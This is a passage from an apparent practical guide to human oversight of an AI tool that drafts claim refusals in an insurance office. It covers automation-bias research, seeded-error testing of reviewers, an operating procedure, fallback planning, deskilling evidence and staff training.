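Some people who had been on the correct side of a medically important threshold, 25% tumour cells, crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. But the mistakes were larger under time pressure, with final estimates in these cases off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

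Participants also moved closer to the AI's estimates when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. That increase was statistically significant. The difference in the size of the mistakes is weaker evidence because it comes from only 19 cases on each side.

The 7% is not directly comparable with the CORA results, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Calculated that way, the rate for physicians in the CORA study would be 17 in 736, or 2.3%, even though they abandoned a right answer in over a third of the cases where CORA's wrong advice could have misled them. Anyone who quotes a rate of automation bias should say what it is a percentage of.

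The experiment used a countdown rather than a long queue, and participants estimated cells by eye rather than reading claims, but it still gives the office no reason to think that 40 seconds is enough. Extra time helps only if people use it to check. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so they did not slow down when something was wrong. The office should specify what the reviewer does in the ten minutes, such as opening the receipt and reading the clause.

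### What managers can see

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that letting a manager see how often each reviewer agrees with an AI tool can backfire, even if the manager's aim is careful review. In the experiment, 450 freelance workers sorted images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be offered more work at higher pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

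When workers' reliance on the AI was visible, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. They feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

Almog told one group of workers that the evaluator knew about their strong records, but they held back just as much. Their fear had some basis. When workers later rated each other, they penalised someone slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though their pay depended on picking the most accurate colleague.

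In the claims office, ranking reviewers by how often they agree with the AI tool could encourage them to overturn correct refusals to look independent. Managers can avoid this by checking reviewers' accuracy on cases with a known answer, which is the information the evaluator had in the better-performing group. Agreement rates are still useful for the team as a whole, but a manager doesn't need to know which reviewer made each decision.

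### When review makes decisions worse

Human review can also make results worse. In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but later studies have found similar problems.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. They did better when the clinician considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Bokov and colleagues report that meta-analyses from 2026 also found average gains for clinicians who used language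 models, but that results varied widely and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable ones went unpublished.

The CORA results show how physicians using an AI can do worse than the AI alone. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians using it reached 82.6%. They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. If they had known each time whether to trust CORA or themselves, they would have reached 94%. The comparison favors CORA because the questions came from public tests that may have been in its language model's training data, and the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between an AI alone and physicians working with it.

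Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an argument that goes further, claiming that in five kinds of cognitive work AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI under their control. Two of the argument's four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care.

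At a catch rate of 65%, reviewers in the claims office correct 15.6 of the 24 wrong refusals a week. If they also overturned more than 2.7% of the 576 correct refusals, they would create more mistakes than they fixed.

That would not automatically justify dropping the review, because this count, like the review rule, leaves out who bears the loss and what claimants have a right to. But it is a reason to let reviewers use information the tool doesn't have. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information, unlike AI predictions, improved radiologists' performance. A reviewer who can phone the claimant or ask for a clearer photograph has a better chance of improving on the tool than one who rereads the same file.

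### Testing with seeded errors

Ordinary work reveals few of the errors that reviewers miss, because a draft with a missed error looks like any other approved draft. The office can check whether reviewers catch errors by seeding some drafts with known ones. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose the office seeds 40 wrong refusals and reviewers catch 26. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78% by Wilson's method. Of the 24 wrong refusals in an ordinary week, reviewers would miss about 8, or between 5 and 12 across that interval. Even at a 50% catch rate, reviewing a refusal would save £20 on average and cost £6, so the test supports keeping the reviews. The head of claims can also use the result to estimate how many claimants will be wrongly refused despite review.

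#### Choosing the errors

The seeds should be mistakes that the tool has really made, taken from the local test and from corrected drafts. If staff invent them, they will probably produce misspelt names and wrong totals, which people catch easily, and the result will look too good. Half of the wrong refusals in the local test involved handwritten or photographed documents, so half of the seeds should too. The results might then look like this:

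| Seeded error | Number | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten or photographed document | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Any other wrong refusal | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 40 | 26 | 65% |

Reviewers would be good at catching the errors that the limits statement describes and bad at catching the rest. Of the 8 wrong refusals that still go out each week, between 6 and 7 would be errors that the statement doesn't describe. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

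A reviewer has caught an error only if they correct it. If the error concerns a receipt, a reviewer who rejects the draft because they doubt the claimant's address has not caught it.

The office also needs to know how many correct refusals reviewers overturn. It can find out without seeds by having a second assessor reread every overturned refusal, probably about 20 a week, and count the ones that were correct.

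#### Keeping the test realistic

If the office planted all 40 test errors in one week, the share of wrong refusals would rise from 4% to 10%, and reviewers would soon become suspicious. Planting ten a week for four weeks would raise the share only to 5.6%. The extra reviews would take 100 minutes a week, so the office should suspend the test whenever there is a backlog of real claims.

Seeded test claims should arrive at all hours, including late on Friday afternoon, and look exactly like other claims. If all the test claimants share a postcode, reviewers will quickly learn to recognise the test claims.

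#### Protecting claimants and staff

No seeded refusal should involve a live claim. The office can copy closed claims, change the identifying details, and give each copy a hidden marker. The system that sends letters and payments must block anything with that marker, and someone should check this with a few test cases before the first seed is used. The telephone number and email address on each copy should reach the quality manager, because a good reviewer may try to contact the claimant. The quality manager keeps a list of the seeds, removes each one after review, and confirms at the end of each day that all are accounted for. The office must also exclude seeds from its claims statistics.

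Managers should tell reviewers in advance that the office uses seeded errors, why it does so, and who will see the results. Reviewers may pay more attention once they know, and the measured catch rate may hold only while testing continues, so a few seeded errors every month would be better than one large test before launch. When a reviewer misses one, the quality manager can show it to them privately the same day.

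The results are too imprecise to rank individuals. If three reviewers share the 40 seeds, each sees about 13. Someone who catches 7 has a catch rate of 54%, but the confidence interval runs from 29% to 77%, so a colleague who catches 10 may be no better. Basing bonuses on these rates would be unfair and would encourage reviewers to hunt for seeds instead of reading claims.

The team's results are also uncertain because they rest on few seeded errors. If reviewers caught 20 of the next 40 seeded errors, the drop from 65% to 50% could easily be chance. Suppose the office responds to the 45% catch rate by showing every document in the file next to each refusal, then seeds another 20 errors of the same kind. Reviewers would have to catch about 16, up from 9, for the office to be reasonably confident that the change had helped.

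## Writing the operating procedure

The ten minutes that the claims office allows for each refusal are useful only if reviewers know what to do in that time. An operating procedure should set out what a particular user does at each step and what record to leave. A policy rarely includes this detail because it covers what an organisation allows and expects of everyone.

Guidance on telling patients about AI shows the difference. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend notifying patients "when appropriate", which leaves a doctor to work out when that is. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It requires clinicians to tell the patient at the start of the session and gives them the wording, so a temporary doctor could follow the instruction on their first day without asking anyone.

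### What the procedure covers

The permitted and forbidden uses come straight from the limits statement. The software should enforce them as far as it can, for example by blocking any draft on an injury claim.

Staff also need to know what data they may enter into which AI tools. *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) describes a policy that bars court staff from putting any document filed in a case into a public AI tool. This includes public documents, because a court might later seal the case. The claims office can use a simpler rule that staff may enter claimants' information into the claims tool but no other AI tool.

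"Check the output" is too vague unless the procedure also names the source to check it against. In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors included misquoted state law, people who did not appear in the case and fake quotes from defendants. A reader would need the statute to catch the misquoted law, the list of parties to catch the wrong names and the court record to catch the fake quotes. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reported that Wingate's chambers now require printed verification of every cited case. That should expose an invented precedent but not the name of someone who isn't in the case.

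The records should let someone reconstruct a decision months later. NHS England allows a clinic to delete the recording of a consultation once a clinician has approved the summary, unless the clinic needs it to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy but destroys the best evidence if the patient later disputes the summary. The claims office should keep the tool's draft with the final letter so that it can count corrections.

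People affected by the tool need to hear about it in time to act. NHS England suggests including a line in letters to say that a tool helped write them and a professional reviewed them. The claims office can put a similar line in its refusals and explain how to ask for a review. It needs different wording for small payouts because nobody reads most of them before they go out.

The remaining parts cover when users should stop using the tool and how they should work without it. Whoever writes the procedure should decide both before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep a queue moving.

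### Three published examples

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a toolkit with a model policy that health organisations can adapt. Henry (2025), in *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs*, lists the minimum the AMA thinks a policy should contain. The table compares that list with the New York courts' policy and NHS England's instructions to healthcare workers and the managers who support them.

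| | NHS England | New York courts | AMA minimum contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Approved products only; clinicians judge which conversations are too sensitive | Listed products only, after training; no legal research with general-purpose tools | Lists of permitted and prohibited uses, with examples |
| Data | Remove unnecessary details about third parties from the note | No confidential information or court filings in public tools | No patients' health information in public tools |
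| Checking | Every note, before it enters the record | All output; summaries for colleagues or the public against the original | Left to the organisation |
| Records | Label letters and notes written with the tool | Not specified | How long to keep recordings and AI output |
| Telling people | At the start of each session, with sample wording | Not specified | When and how, as the organisation decides |
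| Stopping | If the patient objects | A supervisor may forbid a use | Not listed |
| Working without the tool | Be ready to write the summary yourself | Not specified | Not listed |

NHS England comes closest to a procedure, but it does not tell clinicians whether to check a note against the recording, the transcript or their memory, or how long a check should take. The New York policy handles data best and disclosure to the public least well. By contrast, California Courts (2025) proposed, in a model policy for the state's courts, a disclosure or watermark on public material if AI generated a substantial portion of it. An organisation that has nothing yet could sensibly use the AMA's list as a table of contents, but it would still have to write the steps.

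### A procedure for a drafted refusal

The claims office's reviewers could follow these ten steps for every refusal. The last one applies at any point.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Failure it prevents | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the version on screen with the limits statement and confirm that the tool may handle this kind of claim | Relying on drafts that nobody has tested | System log of version and claim type |
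| 2 | Check that the file is complete; if not, ask for the missing document and hold the claim | Refusing an incomplete claim | Checklist, or the request to the claimant |
| 3 | Open every document, including photographs, and compare it with the draft | Calling a receipt missing when it is in the file | System log of documents opened |
| 4 | Read the cited clause in the policy that applied on the date of the loss | Citing a genuine clause that does not support the refusal | Clause number and policy edition |
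| 5 | If a document is unclear, phone the claimant or ask for a better copy | Guessing | Call note or letter |
| 6 | Approve or reject the draft, and select the document or clause that settles the claim | Approving out of habit | Decision, name, time and selected item |
| 7 | Correct the letter inside the claims tool and in no other AI tool | Leaking the claimant's data | Edit history, where pasted text stands out |
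| 8 | Check that the letter explains the refusal plainly, mentions the AI tool and tells the claimant how to get another look; then send it | Leaving the claimant unable to challenge a mistake | Copy of the letter |
| 9 | Report any error in the draft, even after correcting it | Letting the same error recur unnoticed | Error report with claim number |
| 10 | If the version is wrong or time runs out, leave the claim undecided and tell the team leader | Approving without checking | Claim marked "undecided", with the reason |

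Under step 6, approving and rejecting should take the reviewer the same effort, because people object less often when objecting takes more work. A log entry recording that a reviewer opened a photograph for two seconds is better evidence than a ticked box, but it does not prove that they looked at it properly, which is still best tested with seeded errors.

The steps also have to fit into 10 minutes. If a trial shows that they take 14, the 600 weekly refusals will need 140 hours instead of 100. The office must then find another 40 hours a week or shorten the procedure. Otherwise reviewers will shorten it themselves, each in their own way.

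### Working without the tool

The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists unavailability among the risks to assess and gives 99.9% uptime as an example of what a contract might specify. That allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. If a tool is paused because of errors, the pause is likely to last much longer, since somebody has to find the fault and test the correction. The Digital Medicine Society's *Implementing AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to prepare rollback procedures and on-call staff before launch, and to rehearse the new workflow. It leaves each hospital to work out how much its staff could do by hand.

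In the claims office, the quality manager or the team leader on shift starts the fallback procedure. That person stops the drafting, holds every unsent refusal, and tells the handlers to work from the claim files. If the tool is only offline, refusals that a reviewer has already approved can still go out. If the office paused the tool because of errors, handlers decide the held claims again without looking at the drafts. Handlers need policy wordings, letter templates and payment limits stored outside the tool.

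The office has 40 handlers, who also answer the telephone and deal with injury claims and complaints. Suppose each can spend three hours a day on claims the tool would have drafted, and a claim takes 30 minutes by hand from opening the file to sending the letter:

claims per day = handlers × hours each ÷ hours per claim = 40 × 3 ÷ 0.5 = 240

About 400 claims arrive each working day, so the backlog grows by 160 a day, or 800 a week. Reviews would normally take only about 22 of those 120 daily hours. The other 98 hours come out of the time for telephone calls, injury claims and complaints, so a second backlog builds up in that work, which the figures for drafted claims do not include.

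Somebody has to choose which claims wait. Without the tool, the office can sort claims only by what is visible on arrival, such as the kind of loss, the amount and the date. It cannot put likely refusals first or last, because nobody knows which claims those are until a handler has read them. Claims where delay does immediate harm, such as a broken boiler in January, should go first, followed by those close to a deadline and then the oldest. Small claims with no sign of hardship can wait. If the office judges handlers by how many claims they close, they will tend to do the small ones first, because those are usually the quickest.

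The 30-minute figure is also an assumption, because staff may not have written a refusal from scratch for months. If they now need 40 minutes, the office can process only 180 claims a day.

### Evidence on lost skill

It is still unclear whether people get worse at a task after using AI for it, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

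Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of examinations. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and a decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

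The study was not a randomised comparison of before and after, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It was also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The Hospitalist quoted the researchers as surprised that the decline was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

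A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
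| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The software had not clearly helped these doctors, so they may never have depended on it.

The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish study is more relevant to a fallback procedure because a tool usually fails while people are used to having it.

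Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it a "reassuring signal", though the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yet in a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

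Some skills may not be worth preserving. The surgeon Nabil Chehade told a conference he had once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but that fifteen or twenty years later they rarely needed to (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). The claims office can't assume that deciding claims and writing letters are skills it can lose, because its fallback depends on people who can do both themselves.

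Rehearsing every three months would be cautious, because the Polish decline appeared within about that time. But no study establishes the right interval, and searching for polyps is very different from reading claims. Each quarter, every handler could spend one three-hour session deciding real claims by hand, in groups of ten. A second person would check the refusals before they went out. The office would learn how long a claim takes and could correct its estimate of 240 a day. Hiding the draft on 30 refusals a week to measure reliance would also give each handler practice on about ten more decisions per quarter.

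### How procedures fail

People can skip a step even when the procedure requires it. Judge Wingate wrote that every draft opinion in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. He later admitted that the faulty order was a draft that should never have reached the public docket. His clerk followed the rule on data by entering no confidential information, but that did not prevent the errors. This does not prove that the chambers were short of time. Skipped checks are easier to document than the reasons for them, so the claims office should time its steps before launch and treat an "undecided" claim as an acceptable result.

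A rule can also fail by leaving staff without a tool they find useful. The use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was apparently unauthorised. FedScoop reported that Judge Neals had banned generative AI for legal research and drafting, but an intern used ChatGPT anyway. Neals then put the ban, which had been verbal, in writing. A written ban helps staff who had not heard of the rule, but not those who knew about it and thought the tool would save them time. It is unknown whether the ban drove the intern to hide the use. New York's courts combine their restrictions with a list of approved products, including a private chat tool that is free for staff, so employees at least have a permitted way to summarise a long document. If reviewers in the claims office paste letters into a chatbot to soften the tone, the office should ask why the claims tool can't do this before adding another prohibition.

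Finally, the software may not match the written procedure. In *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, Henry (2025) recounts one case. Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician and AMA executive, was treating a six-month-old who needed little more than oxygen when a new tool displayed an 85% risk of death. The hospital had never tested the tool on children and had forgotten to restrict it to adults. Lozovatsky recognised the mistake, but a less experienced doctor might have changed the child's treatment.

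Documents also go out of date quickly. New York's October 2025 list of approved products describes ChatGPT as using models "like GPT-4o", which OpenAI has since replaced several times, although the list includes a warning to check it regularly. NHS England published its instructions on patient information for note-taking tools on 24 March 2026, and a week later stopped updating the website that carried them. Its adoption guidance, first published in April 2025, reached its third version in July 2026. NHS England also warns that products built on language models may introduce new functions unintentionally, so a note-taking tool could start suggesting treatments without any procedure to cover that function.

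In the claims office, the systems manager should therefore not release an update until someone has worked through all ten steps on the new version and corrected the page. If reviewers see a button that the procedure does not cover, they should leave it alone and report it.

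## Training staff and testing whether they are ready

A reviewer can memorize the ten steps of the procedure and still be unable to carry them out. For example, reading the cited policy clause helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it supports the refusal or merely mentions the subject. The claims office has to teach that skill and test each reviewer for it before launch.

### What the rules ask

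Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers whatever the risk of their tool, so it would cover the claims office if it operated in the EU. The original text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, required deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has instead required deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

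The measures must still take account of what staff already know, how they will use the tool and whom it affects. But a deployer could probably comply without checking whether anyone had learned anything. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, requires no certificate but recommends role-specific training, records, evaluation and refreshers. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

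In memorandum M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" of operators of high-impact AI systems. Training should be specific to the system and how staff use it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. Each agency decides how often to repeat the training.

### Trained physicians and wrong advice

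*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had each completed a general 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

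| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

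The course was therefore not enough protection, though it may still have helped. Because every participant had taken it, the result doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more than 14 points or the same amount.

The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the loss hard to interpret. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so a physician who spotted all three errors and worked alone would still have had less help. The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but it may partly reflect the missing help.

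A second Pakistani trial suggests how much that help raises scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared 58 trained physicians with and without access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice helped as much in the first trial, physicians who rejected all three wrong recommendations and worked alone on those cases would have averaged about 14 points less over all six, which is almost exactly the loss observed. The match may be a coincidence, since the trials involved different physicians and perhaps different cases, and some participants may well have been misled. But the first trial needed a group without AI to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of losing good advice.

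### Why the trials cannot measure what training adds

In the United States, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 but no course in using it, while another 25 had only their usual reference works. The GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. This result does not establish that training raised the benefit of a language model from 2 points to 27.5.

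| | US trial, no AI course | Second Pakistani trial, AI course |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Late 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without a model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with a model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% |

Almost all of the contrast comes from the physicians who had no model. Among those who had one, the trained group in Pakistan scored no higher than the untrained group in the United States. A group that starts at 43% has far more room to improve than one that starts at 74%. The trials also differ in country, year, time limit and choice of average, any of which could have contributed.

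To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign both the course and the access at random, which produces four groups. The calculation is then:

effect of training on the benefit of AI = (trained with AI − trained without AI) − (untrained with AI − untrained without AI)

None of the three trials has all four groups. The second Pakistani trial shows that trained physicians benefit from a model, but it cannot show that the training caused the benefit.

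Experience with the tool is not a clear guide either. In the US trial, physicians who used language models at least monthly gained 5 points from access and the others lost half a point, but the intervals around both figures were wide and overlapped heavily.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Every West Point student learns about AI. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer.

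On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between individuals, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets failed to follow good advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%.

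The finding about good advice is the weaker of the two. Cadets each saw five easier images and received AI advice in 44% of scenarios, so there should be about 519 trials with AI advice on those images. Kahn and colleagues counted 516. They say they included only trials where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their count seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

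The study also cannot show that training made the cadets more careful. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed it, which is slight evidence against AI education as the explanation.

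The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from the extensively tested advisers and in 4.6% after advice from the others. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' result is encouraging for anyone writing a limits statement, because it shows that some people use information about how far to trust an adviser, though others evidently ignore it.

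### Teaching the tool's own errors

The physicians' course covered language models in general, but the claims office can teach staff where its own tool goes wrong, because it has already learned this from its local test.

Evidence for this approach is limited. In 2023, Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong told people how an AI performed on particular kinds of case, in experiments with 225 participants who judged online reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was accurate. These were short experiments rather than workplace training, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts.

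Some errors leave clues that a trainer can point out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. A trainer could therefore show reviewers a draft that reports a receipt as missing, alongside a file that lists that receipt.

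The office can also test whether its course works. It could train 20 randomly chosen handlers out of its 40, give all 40 the same test, and then train the other 20 before they approve any refusals. If each person judged 12 wrong drafts, the comparison would probably detect a 15-percentage-point improvement in the catch rate, but it could easily miss a 5-point improvement.

### A training plan by role

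*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) groups staff by what they do with AI rather than by seniority. Everyone learns the basic risks. People whose job involves a particular system learn how it fails and how to verify its output. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems also take a documented competence assessment, which the employer reviews at least once a year or when the system changes.

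The claims tool is not high-risk under the AI Act, so its reviewers would belong in the middle group. Under the framework, employers should keep records of that group's training on the specific system and explain in writing how the training fits people's roles and the risks, but they do not have to assess competence. The office should assess its reviewers anyway, because nothing else would stop 24 wrong refusals a week from reaching claimants.

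| Role | What they must be able to do | Practice | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (all 40 handlers) | Find the tool's errors and leave correct drafts alone | Four hours on past claims, deciding each one before seeing the answer | Work-sample test |
| Anyone who explains refusals by telephone | Give the reason in plain words and send a doubtful claim back | One hour of practice calls, including one about a wrong refusal | A supervisor listens to a call |
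| Quality manager and team leaders | Pause the tool, start the fallback procedure and manage seeded errors | Half a day with the test copy of the system | A timed drill without help |
| Systems manager and analyst | Recognise when an update makes test results or training out of date | Work through the ten steps on a new version | Find a change that a colleague has hidden in the test copy |
| Head of claims and operations director | Interpret the error rates, ask where a statement came from and refuse to launch | Two hours with the test results and the auditor's objections | Explain to the auditor why about eight wrong refusals a week would still go out |

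Contractors and temporary staff need the same preparation as the people whose work they do. Article 4 covers them too.

Giving 40 handlers four hours of practice and four of testing each would take 320 hours and cost £11,520, at the review cost of £6 per ten minutes. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would stop another 2.4 wrong refusals a week, worth £2,400, so the training would pay for itself in about five weeks. No study shows that training would achieve this increase, which is another reason to measure the result.

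### A test made of real work

Staff who know that language models invent facts may still miss an invented fact in a claim file, so a quiz about AI, though cheaper, would not show whether they are ready. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which involved performing a task. They propose *work-sample tests*, in which people do a piece of the job under controlled conditions. Their institute is developing such a test commercially, and their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates. The measurement theory behind their proposal is mostly much older and does not depend on that evidence.

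The claims office could give each reviewer 24 refusals from past claims, 12 drafted correctly and 12 incorrectly, over two two-hour sittings. Half the incorrect drafts should involve handwritten or photographed documents, as in the local test. Some of the correct drafts should too, because otherwise a reviewer could do well by rejecting every draft that depends on handwriting.

The local test found only 16 wrong refusals, too few for both practice and testing. Staff can recreate the same kinds of error in other past files, for example by editing a draft to list a photographed receipt as missing. They should make these edits themselves rather than ask a language model to write a false draft. When Peh and colleagues told the model in their test to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error.

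Reviewers should not have access to any other AI tool during the test. In the same simulations, a model given both a draft and its source corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A reviewer could therefore pass by pasting each claim into a chatbot, which the procedure forbids at work.

For each rejected draft, the reviewer should name the document or clause that makes it wrong. Otherwise, someone could be right half the time by guessing. If someone without the skill can answer a question correctly with probability *c*, a test needs roughly (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*) times as many questions to measure people as well as a test on which guessing never works. For *c* = 0.5, that is three times as many.

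Reviewers should then answer a few questions with the file closed, such as "What settled this claim?" Peh and colleagues borrow the idea from programming courses, where about a third of students in one study struggled to explain code they had handed in. A reviewer who cannot explain why a refusal was right may have approved it without reading the file.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A test that counted only the AI errors people caught would reward them for distrusting the AI. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who overrode an AI's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. More detailed advice and explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% by making people follow the AI more often, but people became no better at telling good advice from bad. Training could likewise make people follow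 the AI more or less often without improving their judgement of its advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. It measures the ability as:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong drafts caught) − *z*(share of right drafts overturned)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who objects equally often to right and wrong drafts scores 0. Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, the usual correction adds a half to each count and one to each total. Three reviewers might score as follows:

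| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts left alone | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1.8 |
| B | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1.2 |
| C | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1.4 |

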